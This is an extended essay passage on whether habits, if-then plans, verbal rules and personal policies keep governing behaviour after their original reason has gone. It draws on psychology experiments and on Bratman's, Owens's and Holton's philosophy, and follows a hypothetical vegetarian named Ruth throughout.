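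### When people have no time to think

It is also possible that the volunteers did form habits and then overrode them. The snack experiments let people press at their own pace, so anyone who felt an urge to press the old key had time to resist it. To test this, an experimenter has to limit how long people have to respond.

In a 2019 experiment by Hardwick and colleagues, which both Wood et al. and Vázquez-Millán and colleagues describe, volunteers learned which key to press for each of four symbols. Some practised in a single session and others over four days. The experimenters then changed the correct keys for two of the symbols. People who had to answer almost at once often pressed the old key, especially if they had practised for four days. When they had longer to prepare, the amount of practice no longer mattered. In *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits*, heavy practice biased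 people towards the old response when they answered within about half a second to a second, but the bias had largely gone when they took about two and a half to three seconds.

A habit can also slow people down without changing what they do. Wood et al. reanalysed three experiments in which volunteers had switched to new responses without much trouble after a change in what earned points. The original researchers had taken this as evidence against habit. But the volunteers were at first about a fifth of a second slower when the new response conflicted with the old one, presumably because they had to hold the old one back. The delay was gone after 36 more trials.

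Even under time pressure, more practice does not always produce more mistakes. In *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task*, Watson, Gladwin and colleagues (2022) devised a game in which players collect ice creams from passing vans and scooters, with about half a second to decide whether to press the space bar. When the experimenters changed which ice creams were worth having, players made mistakes that fitted their earlier training. Longer practice made the responses feel more automatic but did not make the players less flexible. After extended training, however, the players whose responses felt most automatic made more of these mistakes. How automatic an action feels is therefore only a weak guide to whether it will outlast its purpose.

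Ruth has much longer than three seconds to choose her lunch, so these experiments suggest that she could easily override her habit and order the beef if she wanted it. But the volunteers had a clear reason to do something new, such as points or money, and the experimenters had just told them about it. Ruth has only lost her reason for ordering her usual lunch. Unless she also wants the beef, she has no particular reason to reconsider.

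A study of exercise by Rebar and colleagues, which Wood et al. also describe, is consistent with this. For two weeks, the researchers recorded how strongly people intended to exercise each day and measured their movement with a sensor. People with stronger exercise habits were more active than others on days when they had little intention of exercising, but the strength of the habit made no difference on days when they firmly intended to exercise. This suggests that habit has most influence when people have no strong wish either way. It isn't evidence about losing a value, because someone who doesn't feel like going for a run on Tuesday may still care about her health.

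Habit can sometimes override a competing desire too, at least in small matters. In another experiment from the same review, hungry volunteers learned to choose carrots whenever a certain abstract image appeared on screen. Later they could choose M&Ms instead. Those who had practised a lot were more likely to stick to carrots when the image appeared than when it didn't, while those who had practised little tended to take the chocolate either way.

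### Whether habits are unusually persistent

In *Habit and persistence* (2024), Bouton, who ran the experiments with rats and tones, found surprisingly little evidence that habits are permanent or more persistent than goal-directed actions, although people often speak of them as the most stubborn part of human behaviour. He asked whether habits are harder to get rid of when the reward stops or no longer depends on the action, whether they return more easily afterwards, and whether they survive a change of surroundings better. On the last question, he found that habits depend more on their surroundings than goal-directed actions do.

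This is consistent with the definition of a habit, which says an action counts as one only if it continues after its result has become unwanted. The devaluation test measures only whether the action persists for a short time in the place where the animal learned it. An action can pass that test and still disappear quickly when the animal moves to another cage.

An action can also be very persistent without being a habit. Bouton notes that the methods that make behaviour persist do not necessarily work by encouraging habit. Unpredictable rewards are a likely example. Animals are slow to give up when they are used to being rewarded only some of the time, yet in Bouton's experiments with tones, the rats that remained goal-directed were the ones given unpredictable rewards. Bouton thinks the purpose of a habit is to make an action automatic and efficient in a particular place, rather than durable.

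This means Ruth's rule was more reliable when it rested on concern for animals, which she felt wherever she was, than it is now as a habit that may work only in the canteen.

Even there it may be less secure than the calculation with fifty lunches suggested. In that model, each lunch has a small effect, so one steak hardly weakens a habit that is years old. But *The Law of Recency* describes experiments in which people's most recent response to a signal mattered more than their most frequent one. If everyday habits work like this, the counter might prompt Ruth to order steak again after she has done so once. Wood et al. object that this research mixes up recency with frequency, and that most experiments on the amount of practice hold recency constant and still find an effect. They also cite Lally's finding that missing an occasion did little damage to a habit. However, skipping the usual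 action is different from doing something else in its place, and Ruth's interruptions are more likely to be of the second kind.

### Whether another goal keeps the habit going

Kruglanski and Szumowska (2020), in *Habitual Behavior Is Goal-Driven*, deny the assumption made so far that a person can keep doing something that no longer serves any of her goals. They argue that people adjust their habits when the results become less valuable or less likely, but more slowly than they adjust other actions, because they pay little attention to the results of what they do routinely. A habit that continues long after its original goal has gone probably now serves a different goal. Ruth at 35 might order the lentils because they are cheap, or because her colleagues would ask questions if she ordered the beef.

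Wood et al. reply that nobody could refute this theory, because however many goals an experimenter ruled out, a defender could always propose another. The psychologist Jan De Houwer has already responded to the popcorn experiments this way, suggesting that people with a strong habit ate the stale popcorn because they valued popcorn as part of going to the cinema. Wood et al. answer that in that case these people would have said they liked it more. This is unconvincing because someone can enjoy eating popcorn at films in general and still give a low rating to the box in front of her.

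The experiment with the handles is better evidence against De Houwer's suggestion. Eating popcorn is part of going to the cinema whichever hand people use, but those with a strong habit became fussier when they had to use their non-dominant hand. De Houwer could still say that eating left-handed spoils the experience for a right-handed person, but his explanation then needs an extra assumption, while the habit explanation predicted the result.

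Asking people why they do something will not settle whether they do it out of habit, because they tend to explain their behaviour by goals. When the popcorn researchers asked 22 people beforehand why they ate popcorn at the cinema, 17 said that it tasted good. In a later study, Mazar and Wood asked coffee drinkers how much tiredness and habit each led them to drink coffee. The participants then reported eight times a day for a week how tired they were, where they were and whether they were drinking coffee. Habit and tiredness had about equal effects, but the participants had thought that tiredness mattered much more. They made the same mistake even when the researchers paid them for accurate answers. So if Ruth says that she just likes lentils, she may have made up a plausible reason for something she does out of habit.

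The two theories do make different predictions if someone names the other goal in advance. Suppose the suggestion is that Ruth orders lentils to avoid her colleagues' questions. She should then feel free to order the beef when they are all away. If she still orders lentils at the same counter, that goal was not what kept her ordering them. If she stops, that counts against Wood's theory, unless her colleagues were part of the setting that triggered the habit. To rule that out, an experimenter would have to remove the goal without changing the setting, for instance by having the colleagues sit with her as usual but making it clear that none of them cares what she eats.

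Another test is to see what Ruth orders when the lentils have run out. If she wants to avoid questions, she will order the mushroom pie. If she only has a habit of ordering lentils, she has no reason to prefer the pie to the beef. The test could mislead, because she might have a broader habit of looking for dishes without meat. But it would work well in a laboratory, where the experimenter controls what people have practised.

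Existing experiments come close to these tests, and they mostly favour Wood. In the carrot experiment, the choice depended on an abstract image that had no plausible connection with anything the volunteers wanted. In a study of runners, the names of places where regular runners usually ran brought running to mind, even when the words appeared too briefly to notice. Reminders of their goals for running had this effect only on occasional runners. It is also hard to think of a goal that would lead someone to press the wrong key after half a second, but that they would abandon two seconds later.

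But none of these experiments lasted for years. They show that a setting can prompt an action without a goal, and several also show how easily people override the prompt once they have a reason to and time to think. Ruth will have had plenty of both over thirteen years of lunches. Habit could be enough to explain why she orders lentils if she has never much wanted anything else. But if she has often wanted the beef and still ordered lentils, some other goal is a more likely explanation, and Kruglanski and Szumowska may well be right about her.

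### What happens after a move

Moving house or changing university removes many of the settings that trigger people's habits, without directly changing what they want. Researchers can therefore use such moves to see what people do when their habits are no longer triggered.

The study of students who changed university, which showed that habits break down when their particular circumstances change, also recorded what the students intended to do. Some had exercised in a kind of place that both universities had, such as an indoor track. Of these, students with a strong exercise habit kept it up after the move whether or not they had much intention of exercising. Those whose place for exercise was different at the new university kept exercising only if they firmly intended to. Watching television followed the same pattern, although it is immediately pleasant and exercise often isn't.

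Wood et al. also report that a campaign for greener behaviour had more effect on people who had recently moved to an area than on long-standing residents. Differences in how much the two groups cared about the environment did not explain this. The campaign probably had more effect on newcomers because they had not yet formed routines that could interfere.

People who move differ from people who stay, and a student in a new city also has new friends, a new timetable and perhaps less money, any of which could affect how often she exercises. The carrot experiment usefully supplements the field studies because the experimenters decided when the image appeared. Even so, the intentions of the students who moved did not vary with how much their surroundings had changed, so it is unlikely that the move had simply altered what they wanted.

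Sometimes people stay where they are but their setting changes. When Facebook altered its site in 2008, frequent users began to post less and occasional users more. Wood et al. infer that the new layout disrupted the frequent users' habit. Those users had also been indifferent to rewards. Unlike occasional users, they did not post more after getting more likes. In British pubs, by contrast, the setting stayed the same when a smoking ban came in, and some regular smokers reported starting to light up before they remembered the ban.

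Research on intentions supports the same conclusion. *Habit Discontinuity, Self-Activation, and the Diminishing Influence of Context Change* cites an analysis of 47 experiments, which found that people's intentions predict their behaviour less well when their surroundings are stable. But it also cites experiments showing that a new situation does not always make people reconsider. People who habitually used one form of transport asked for less information before choosing how to make a journey, even in unfamiliar circumstances. For example, someone who has always driven to work may drive on the first morning at a new address without looking up the buses.

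A move therefore does less damage to Ruth's rule if she still cares about animals when it happens. If she changes jobs at 30, she will lose the habit of ordering lentils at the old counter, but she will look for a meatless dish at the new one and start to form another habit there. If she changes jobs at 35, when she no longer cares about animals, she will not have that reason to look for one.

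## Rules adopted by decision: if-then plans and verbal instructions

Ruth gave up meat one evening at 22 and chose the lentils the next day, before repetition could have made her rule a habit. A decision can evidently govern behaviour by itself for a while, and perhaps it can continue to do so after the reason for it has gone. Psychologists have studied this using plans people make for themselves and instructions an experimenter gives them.

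### How an if-then plan works

"I want to stop eating meat" states a goal. "If I reach the canteen counter, I will ask for the lentils" is an if-then plan, because it names a situation and a response. *If-then planning* (Bieleke, Keller and Gollwitzer, 2021) describes two processes that seem to make such plans work. The situation becomes easier to notice, and can even distract people from another task. The plan also links the situation to the response in memory, so the response starts quickly and without further deliberation, such as comparing the lentils with the beef.

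*The Interplay Between Goal Intentions and Implementation Intentions* (Sheeran, Webb and Gollwitzer, 2005) cites a study in which some women wrote down when, where and how they would make an appointment for cervical screening. Medical records showed that 92 per cent of them went for screening, compared with 69 per cent of women who made no such plan.

Gollwitzer calls these plans "instant habits" because one decision creates the kind of link that a habit acquires through repetition. If he is right, Ruth could have formed that link in a minute instead of over months of lunches. Her plan might also have worked in more places than a habit does. Bieleke and colleagues describe a study in which 133 office workers planned how to deal with obstacles to exercise. Some planned for ten specific obstacles, such as a closed gym, and others only for being "tempted not to be physically active". Two months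 later, both groups reported exercising more than before, and the general plan had worked as well as the specific ones. A plan that began "if I open a menu" might therefore help Ruth at a foreign wedding, where nothing would trigger her canteen habit.

### Whether the plan needs its goal

Sheeran and colleagues ran two experiments to test whether people still follow a plan after their commitment to its goal has weakened. They worried that someone might, for example, eat the low-fat lunch she had planned even though she hardly intended to diet any more.

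In the first, 85 British students wrote down how many hours they intended to study on each day of the following week, outside lectures and seminars. The researchers then asked a randomly chosen group of them to write down where and when they would study. A week later, everyone reported how much they had studied. The average intention was 2.8 hours a day. Among students who intended about 4.2 hours, those with a plan studied roughly 1.4 hours a day more than those without. At the average intention the difference was 0.7 hours, and among those who intended only 1.4 hours it was 0.3, which could easily have been due to chance.

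Plans may have helped everyone almost in proportion to the hours they intended to study. The researchers concluded that plans help only people with strong goals, but they measured the strength of a goal by those hours, and a student who intends to study for 1.4 hours has only that time to plan. The gain was about 25 per cent of the intended study time for the least ambitious students, 27 per cent for those of average ambition and 34 per cent for the most ambitious.

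Sheeran and colleagues saw that this measure was unusual, so they also reanalysed an earlier study of attendance at workplace safety courses. That study measured how strongly people intended to go and objectively recorded who went. Plans clearly raised attendance among people with strong intentions but made no difference among those with weak ones. This is better evidence that a plan depends on its goal.

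The second experiment tested whether the goal has to be active at the moment of acting. Forty-five psychology students solved picture puzzles after hearing that accuracy mattered most. Before the puzzles, some told themselves they would press the key as quickly as possible once they thought they had an answer. The others made an irrelevant plan about the questions at the end of the session. Everyone then did a word search, which for half the students contained words such as "rapid" and "sprint". The researchers meant these words to activate a goal of being fast without the students noticing.

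Among students who had seen the speed words, those with the speed plan took 4.0 seconds per puzzle and the others took 6.6. Among students who had seen neutral words, the times were 5.4 and 6.1 seconds. The difference after neutral words was not statistically significant, and the researchers concluded that the plan had no effect unless the goal was active. But with only 40 students left in the analysis, about ten to a group, they could not rule out a modest effect there. The results support the weaker claim that the plan had more effect when the goal was active.

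Sheeran and colleagues found this reassuring because people need not fear getting stuck with a plan that no longer serves them. It is discouraging for Ruth at 22 if she wants her plan to hold after she stops caring. But nobody in either experiment made a plan for the sake of something they cared about and then lost interest. The students with weak intentions to study had them from the start, and may have filled in their timetables half-heartedly. The puzzle experiment is closer to Ruth's case because the speed words came after the plan, but the researchers had suggested the goal a few minutes earlier.

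It is also uncertain whether a single plan could last thirteen years. *The effectiveness of implementation intentions in children*, a meta-analysis, found no significant decline in the effect of plans over time. However, 35 of its studies measured the effect within a day, and the studies with the longest follow-ups, up to nearly four years, had usually repeated the planning sessions.

Plans help people put up with small penalties. Bieleke and colleagues report three experiments in which 240 students matched coloured cards on a screen as quickly as they could. One correct card always appeared first, so choosing it was the fastest response, but it brought a penalty. Some students had only the goal of being quick, while others had an if-then plan for which key to press. The table shows how often they chose the early card in the first and last quarters of the session.

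| Penalty for choosing the early card | Goal only | If-then plan |
|---|---|---|
| White noise | 74% → 60% | 72% → 70% |
| Repeated key presses | 73% → 63% | 74% → 77% |
| Loss of money | 60% → 39% | 72% → 31% |

The plan kept people going when they faced a nuisance, but not when they faced a real loss. Similarly, a plan might get Ruth to wait in a long queue for the lentils, but fail if she badly wanted the beef. The experiments don't show whether people keep to a plan that has become pointless, though, because these students still had their goal.

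### The test for instant habits

Van Timmeren and de Wit (2022), in *Instant habits versus flexible tenacity*, point out that the card experiments cannot show whether a plan is a habit, because a habit would also weaken if every repetition brought a penalty. Outcome devaluation avoids this problem because people have to act before they experience the result again.

The researchers used Watson and colleagues' ice cream game. Players first learned by trial and error which of four ice creams each of eight vans delivered, and pressed the space bar only for ice creams that earned points. Before each of another 24 rounds, some players read out if-then plans about the vans ("If I see this van, I will press"), and others read out goals about the ice creams ("For this ice cream, I will press"). For the test, the researchers kept changing which ice creams earned points and covered the ice creams with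 a banner. Each van still delivered the same ice cream, so players who remembered the deliveries could work out when to press.

An instant habit should cause the player to make mistakes when an ice cream's value has changed. It should help, or at least do no harm, if the value has stayed the same, because the old response is still correct.

The plans did not produce this pattern. In the first experiment, with 60 people, those who had used plans were worse at pressing when they should, whether or not the ice cream's value had changed. In the second, 30 people used plans for half the vans and goals for the other half, and they did worse overall with the plan vans. Neither experiment found that plans worsened performance significantly more when the value had changed, although the second was too imprecise to rule this out.

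Van Timmeren and de Wit attribute the mistakes to players not having learned which van delivered which ice cream. When asked just before the test, players who had used plans knew less about this, and players who knew less did worse in the test. Someone who has the instruction "if I see this van, I will press" can collect every point in training without noticing what the van brings. When she then learns that Magnums lose points, she doesn't know which vans bring Magnums, so she has to guess. She also makes mistakes with vans whose ice cream has kept its value, because she doesn't know which ones they are.

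A later experiment supports this explanation. Van Timmeren, O'Doherty and colleagues, in *Can the Brain Strategically Go on Automatic Pilot?* (2023), mixed up the vans more in early training, so that players had to pay attention to the deliveries from the start. Forty-one people then used plans for some vans and goals for others while in a brain scanner. Plans again made them faster and more accurate early on, and reduced activity in the anterior caudate, a region associated with goal-directed control. But this time the plans did not make players less flexible in the test, and the scans did not show a shift towards the regions associated with habit.

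It matters whether a player presses for the wrong van out of ignorance or habit, because the remedies differ. Telling her what the van delivers will solve the problem if she doesn't know, but if she presses out of habit, she may already know that it brings a Magnum and press anyway.

Someone who has forgotten what her rule was for is like the player who doesn't know the deliveries. Suppose Ruth at 35 remembers only that she once had a good reason for not eating meat. Losing her concern for animals would not lead her to drop the rule, because she no longer connects the two. She might keep it for years out of trust in her younger self, even without a habit. But if a friend reminded her that her reason was concern for pigs, she could drop the rule at once, whereas a habit could survive the reminder. Forgetting the reason would also make the rule harder to apply, because she couldn't work out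 whether it covered mussels or whether finishing a friend's leftover steak was a harmless exception.

If-then plans can also work against habits. In *An experimental investigation of breaking learnt habits with verbal implementation intentions*, a 2018 study, people learned to respond for various outcomes, some of which were then made worthless. Plans helped them hold back their old responses when the outcomes were abstract, but not when the outcomes were snacks. Ruth at 35 might use a new plan to break the lentil routine. The plan she made in a minute at 22 gives her little protection if she can replace it just as quickly.

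### Instructions that outlast their payoffs

Research on verbal rules seems to point the other way. Behaviour analysts, psychologists who explain behaviour by its consequences, have long argued that people who follow a rule pay less attention to what their actions achieve. *Instructional Influence on Human Performance* (Shimoff and Matthews, 1980) retells an example from the psychologist B. F. Skinner. A blacksmith works the bellows while watching the fire, and stops if it goes out. His apprentice works the bellows from another room, following a rule about how to move the handle, and may keep pumping just as hard after the fire goes out.

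Shimoff and Matthews created a similar situation with students who pressed a telegraph key to earn points worth a cent each. At first, a press could earn a point only if at least four seconds had passed since the previous one. Six students got no instructions about the key, and the experimenters taught them to press it by rewarding movements increasingly close to a press. Another eight saw a demonstration and read the instruction "You must press slowly; pressing too rapidly will not work." Later, the experimenters cut the required pause to one second without telling the students. Pressing once a second could then earn up to four times as much.

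Four of the six uninstructed students sped up, all within ten minutes. Five of the eight instructed students never did, and the other three took longer. This fits the theory, but the groups are very small. Even if the instruction had made no difference, groups of this size would show a gap at least this large more than half the time.

In a companion experiment, pressing faster brought hardly any extra money. Six of eleven uninstructed students sped up after the experimenters removed the required pause, compared with four of ten instructed students. Three of the uninstructed students who did not speed up had been pressing so slowly that they had no chance to discover the change. Shimoff, Catania and Matthews (1981), in *Uninstructed Human Responding*, reported the same overall pattern with this method. They also found that instructed students usually kept pressing slowly even after encountering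 the new conditions, so ignorance of the change does not explain the result.

Following a correct rule can look exactly like responding to the rewards. Hayes, Brownstein and colleagues (1986), in *Instructions, Multiple Schedules, and Extinction*, gave 55 students a button and alternated between two conditions. In one, every eighteenth press earned a reward, so pressing fast was best. In the other, a press earned a reward only after a six-second pause. Some students had no instructions about speed, while others were told in writing to press slowly, to press quickly, or to do each at the appropriate time. After two sessions the rewards stopped.

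Some students had varied their speed correctly without a rule telling them to, and their pressing changed when the payoffs stopped. Pressing did not change among students who could have been varying their speed because of the instructions, even though their earlier pressing had looked equally well adapted.

The way an experimenter presents a rule may affect how tightly people hold on to it. Shimoff and Matthews told three further students that the task was to solve a problem, namely how to earn the most points. The required pause then alternated between four seconds and one. Two of the three clearly pressed faster whenever the pause was short. With so few students, this only suggests that people hold on to a rule less tightly when they have its purpose in mind. Someone whose rule is "no meat" might be more likely to keep it after the facts change than someone whose rule is "no meat, as long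 as it helps the animals".

In another experiment, Shimoff and Matthews stopped every ten minutes and asked students to write down what earned points. Students usually described the payoffs accurately before they began pressing efficiently, but some described them correctly and still pressed inefficiently.

### More recent experiments and their weaknesses

In *Persistent Rule-Following in the Face of Reversed Reinforcement Contingencies*, Harte, Barnes-Holmes and colleagues (2017) showed people one image on each trial and had them choose among three others. The rule was to pick the image least like the first. Some people received this rule in plain words. For others, it contained the unfamiliar word "beda", and they had to work out from a chain of synonyms and opposites that the word meant "least like". After a number of trials, the payoffs reversed. Following the rule was now wrong every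 time, which made the change obvious.

People kept to the plain rule longer than to the one with the unfamiliar word if they had followed their rule for 100 trials before the reversal, but not if they had followed it for ten. The 100-trial experiment, which was the second, also included people who had no rule. *A Functional Contextual Account of Background Knowledge in Categorization* reports that people with the plain rule persisted longest, followed by those whose rule had the unfamiliar word, then those with no rule. A decision and a history of success may therefore strengthen each other. Practice alone is unlikely to explain the result, because people without a rule had the same task and persisted least.

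The first experiment's result is hard to interpret. Harte and colleagues excluded people who did not meet the performance criteria, which removed 22 of the 42 who had to work out the unfamiliar word but only 7 of the 25 who got the plain rule. The people left in the two groups may have differed in ability or patience, even though the researchers had assigned everyone at random.

Kissi, Harte and colleagues (2020), in *The rule-based insensitivity effect*, reviewed the field and found 21 experiments on adults that met their standards. Only 11 compared people who had a rule with people who had none, and in all 11, people with a rule were more likely to continue the old behaviour after the payoffs changed. That is unlikely to be luck, but the reviewers counted only the direction of each result, not its size or statistical significance. They also left out unpublished work, which might have supported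 the effect less.

Their main criticism is that none of the 11 studies checked whether the people without instructions were following rules of their own. Students who have to find out how to earn points will form theories, such as "press slowly", and act on them. If so, the experiments compared someone else's rule with one's own, rather than a rule with no rule, and the results suggest that people give up their own more easily. This makes the results hard to apply to Ruth, whose rule was her own idea. Fourteen of the 21 experiments studied only rules supplied by the experimenter.

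People may also keep to an experimenter's rule because they think the experimenter wants them to. Kissi and colleagues cite earlier evidence that the effect is weaker when the experimenter is out of the room. Harte and colleagues describe a study in which adolescents with more symptoms of depression persisted longer with an outdated rule, but only if they believed that the researchers were monitoring whether they followed it. This kind of persistence depends on a present motive to please or obey someone, whereas Ruth has no experimenter to please.

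### Changed payoffs and changed wants

In all the experiments on instructions, the payoffs changed but the students wanted points or money throughout, and some kept following a rule that was no longer the best way to get them. Ruth, by contrast, no longer wants what her rule achieves, although it does as much for animals when she is 35 as it did when she was 22. The experiments would be closer to her case if she still cared about animals but kept abstaining despite good evidence that it made no difference to them.

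People who keep a rule when it works against their wants won't necessarily keep one that merely no longer serves them. The apprentice can't see the fire and still wants his wages, so he goes on pumping after it is out. If he stopped caring about his wages and the forge, he would have no reason to touch the bellows, however well he knew the rule.

This also explains how the research on instructions can be consistent with Sheeran's results. A person may need a goal in order to follow a rule, yet fail to check whether the rule still serves that goal. If Ruth's concern for animals faded too slowly for her to notice, she might keep abstaining for some time, believing she was doing it for the animals. She might then give up the rule if something made her ask whether she still cared.

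A better test would train some people by instruction and others by trial and error, and then take away their interest in the points. The experimenter could give everyone the top prize in advance and put something more enjoyable within reach. If the instructed people still kept pressing the key for longer than the others, with nobody watching, this would suggest that people can keep following a rule after they stop wanting what it gets them. None of the 21 experiments in the review did this, because the reviewers had selected studies in which the rule itself became inaccurate. The ice cream experiments did change what people wanted, at least within a game, and they gave no clear sign that an if-then plan made people keep their old responses.

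## Why plans and policies resist reconsideration

An if-then plan covers one kind of moment, such as reaching the canteen counter. Ruth's decision at 22 was broader, because she settled what to do about meat in general so that she would not have to keep deciding. Michael Bratman's theory of planning explains how a policy like this can govern what a person does for years, simply because she never reconsiders it.

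### What plans are for

Bratman, in *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), gives two reasons why people plan instead of deciding each thing as it comes up. Deliberation takes time, which is often short when the moment to act arrives. People also need to coordinate their actions with what others are doing and with what they themselves will do later.

Bratman gives the example of intending to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening. He has to work out how to reach the airport, and his other plans rule out some of the options. He can't take the afternoon limousine because he is meeting an old friend, so he compares the speed and cost of a cab and a bus. He doesn't ask whether to go home. In Bratman's view, the intention determines which options he compares, rather than being one more reason alongside speed and cost. This role is justified only because planning helps people get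 what they want overall.

Ruth's policy works the same way. When she opens a menu, she chooses between the lentils and the mushroom pie and does not consider the steak. If she kept asking whether to be a vegetarian, the policy would not save her any thought, and her friends would not know what to cook for her. Plans therefore have to be stable. Bratman thinks someone who has formed an intention will normally leave the matter closed unless a relevant belief or desire changes, and will sometimes leave it closed even then.

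### When to think again

Bratman imagines that he has decided to go to the theatre instead of a piano concert. At the door he finds that tickets cost more than he expected, though he can still afford one. If he reconsidered, he might choose the theatre anyway and gain nothing from the extra thought. Or he might now prefer the concert, but by too little to justify the effort of reconsidering. Reconsidering is worthwhile only if he would change his mind and gain enough from the change to outweigh that effort.

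People can't carefully work out every time whether to reconsider a plan, because they would get stuck deliberating about whether to deliberate. They rely instead on habits that determine which news prompts them to think again. Bratman judges these habits by their long-term results. If a habit of leaving certain questions closed serves someone well enough, she acts reasonably when she follows it and carries out her old intention, even when she would have dropped that intention had she thought about it.

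Suppose Ruth eats out 200 times a year and needs ten minutes to work out whether a particular meat dish would do any harm. Working it out every time would take her about 33 hours a year. If she finds five harmless dishes, she has spent more than six hours for each one she found, so she is better off not asking.

Stability also makes people dependable. Bratman is more willing to arrange lunch with someone who rarely reconsiders such plans. A person starting to write a book can more easily justify the early sacrifices if she knows she won't treat every difficulty as an excuse to give up.

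But Bratman sets a limit, which he takes from the philosopher J. J. C. Smart's objection to the view that people should keep to whichever rules have the best consequences. Smart argued that someone who follows a rule only because it does good, and who sees that breaking it this time would do more good, is guilty of "superstitious rule-worship" if she still keeps it. Bratman likewise holds that someone has to reconsider a plan if it is obvious to her that she would do better to drop it, even allowing for the time and effort of rethinking, unless she has a special reason to distrust her own judgement.

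This kind of stability protects Ruth's policy from doubts too small to be worth settling and from doubts that never occur to her, but not once she clearly sees that she would be better off without the policy.

### Making an exception and giving up the rule

A plan to fly on Sunday covers one occasion, but a policy applies repeatedly, so a person can set it aside once without giving it up. Bratman discussed this in a 1989 article on personal policies. If Ruth is a vegetarian and her elderly aunt has spent the day roasting a chicken, Ruth can ask whether her rule should apply tonight, which is a narrower question than whether to have the rule at all. She may eat the chicken and remain a vegetarian without having to decide again to be one.

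A good policy also limits which considerations can raise even the narrower question. Owens (2017), in *Habitual agency*, describes someone whose policy is to run every lunchtime. A tropical storm should make him think about staying in, but a summer shower should not, although getting wet is a real inconvenience, because his policy excludes discomfort from consideration but not danger. For Ruth, the smell of a barbecue is like the shower, and her doctor's advice to eat red meat for two weeks is like the storm.

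This gives a policy an advantage over a habit. In the earlier calculation, ten lunches of beef on doctor's orders were enough to end Ruth's lentil habit for good. If she still has the policy, she has only suspended it, and she goes back to lentils on the fifteenth day because she still intends to. But two weeks of eating beef may make her question why she gave it up.

Other plans can also make a policy harder to abandon. By 35, Ruth has friends who choose restaurants with her in mind, and she has agreed to cook for a vegetarian supper club every month. If she gave up the rule, she would have to rethink these arrangements too, so reopening the question takes more effort. Bratman also describes what he calls a snowball effect, in which the early steps of a plan create new reasons to finish it. For example, someone who has bought a non-refundable plane ticket has a reason to travel that she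 lacked when she first decided to go.

However, the effort of rethinking protects a policy less than it protects a single plan. Bratman's theatregoer can improve only one evening by changing his mind. Ruth would have to think through her arrangements once, but would then enjoy her dinners more for decades. Even if she liked only one dinner a week slightly better, that would be about a thousand dinners in twenty years. Once she suspects that she would change her mind, finding out is almost certainly worth a few hours. An unwanted policy must therefore survive mainly because she never suspects that she would change her mind.

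### When the concern has gone

Bratman's 1992 article deals with changes of belief, and he assumes throughout that the person's basic desires stay the same. But he says that a change of desire can also lead a person to reconsider, so Ruth's loss of concern for animals is the kind of change that should make her reconsider her rule. The theatregoer sees the new price when he tries to buy a ticket, but Ruth has no such moment because her concern fades only a little each year.

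Ruth's policy could continue without the concern behind it. *How Is Strength of Will Possible?* (Holton 2003) argues that an intention can move people to act even after they have lost the desire that led them to form it. Holton rejects the common philosophical view that every action needs a present desire behind it. If he is right, Ruth at 35 may choose a vegetarian restaurant in an unfamiliar city, where she has no habits to guide her, just because she intends not to eat meat and has not asked herself why.

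Then her nephew asks her what is wrong with eating pigs. She starts to give her usual answer and notices that it no longer means anything to her. Owens thinks that a policy stops making sense at this point. A person need not remember why she adopted a policy, since part of its use is that it lets her forget. But if she knows that her reasons have gone, she has to reconsider. His example is a man who runs every morning because he thinks it will add five years to his life, and who then learns that running is more likely to give him a seizure. If he carried on purely out of policy, he would be like someone obeying a hypnotist.

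The argument also applies to Ruth, although the runner has learned a new fact and she has only stopped caring about what her policy achieves. Not thinking about her reasons did not matter as long as she would have endorsed them if asked, but now someone has asked and she does not endorse them.

Owens believes that a habit can survive this discovery. He uses "habit" more broadly than psychologists do, to include choices that a person makes consciously but without weighing their merits, because she has often chosen the same way before. In his example, a man called Chris arrives at a beach where nearly everyone is naked, thinks "I don't go naked in public" and keeps his trunks on, though he sees no merit in wearing them there. Owens finds this perfectly intelligible. A habit can grow out of many choices made for different reasons, so it does not depend on any one reason as a policy does.

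Ruth might similarly tell her nephew "I just don't eat meat" and order the lentils. For Owens, this makes sense unless she comes to think there is nothing good about being someone who abstains. But he is explaining how an action can be intentional when the agent sees no good in it. He does not claim that Chris has a reason to keep his trunks on. Ruth's rule may persist in this form, but Owens's explanation does not show that it binds her.

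### Resolutions and changes of mind

Richard Holton calls an intention a resolution when someone makes it especially firm because they expect to be tempted. In his example, he judges in the afternoon that he should work that evening, but he knows that by then he will want to do something else, so he resolves to work. Someone who drops a resolution because of the desires it was formed to defeat is weak-willed if giving in was unreasonable, whereas someone who drops an ordinary intention because of a new desire is only fickle.

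On this account, weakness of will is different from acting against one's better judgement. Holton compares two men who are both convinced that they should give up meat. One is weak-willed because he keeps vowing to stop and then succumbing to rare steaks. The other cheerfully admits that he is inconsistent. Something is wrong with him too, but he is not weak-willed, because he has never intended to stop and so has no resolution to break.

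Holton thinks that people keep resolutions mainly by refusing to reconsider them. Reconsidering a resolution means suspending it while thinking, and someone who does this in front of a steak will probably decide to eat it. She still has to remember the resolution so that she notices when she is about to break it. Holton calls reminding oneself of a resolution without reopening the question "rehearsal". He points out that some thoughts are easier to avoid than others. People told not to think of the number two will think of it at once, but they can easily obey an instruction not to do a long multiplication, because it takes many steps. Revising a resolution also takes several steps, so a person can stop partway.

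He finds support in the psychologist Walter Mischel's experiments with young children. A child could ring a bell at any time and get one cookie, or wait for an adult to come back and get two. Mischel expected the sight of the reward to help them wait, but children who could see the cookies did much worse. Those who managed to wait covered their eyes, sang or made up games, and one took a nap. Other experiments suggest that even thinking about the benefits of holding out can weaken people's resolve, if they are not much greater than the benefits of giving in. So Ruth at a barbecue may do better to talk about football than to think about the lives of pigs.

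Holton also argues that willpower is a separate faculty that tires like a muscle. He relies on experiments in which people who had made themselves eat radishes instead of chocolate gave up sooner on a puzzle. But Martin Hagger and colleagues looked for the effect in 23 laboratories in 2016, and Kathleen Vohs and colleagues in 36 laboratories in 2021, and both teams found it to be close to zero. As Holton said, the experiments he relied on did not test his idea that people keep resolutions by not reconsidering them, so that idea does not depend on them.

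Holton's account less clearly covers a sincere change of judgement. Temptation often changes what people think as well as what they want. By the end of a party, someone who resolved to have one drink may honestly believe that a third would do no harm. In *Rational Resolve* (2004), Holton answers that she can reasonably avoid reconsidering both what to do and what it would be best to do. Her judgement has then changed only potentially, because she has not drawn the conclusion she would reach if she thought about it. *We don't torture* (Holton 2017) extends this to moral resolutions, which protect people against the rationalisations that temptation produces. If Ruth has resolved to eat no meat, for example, she need not assess the thought that this particular pig probably had a happy life.

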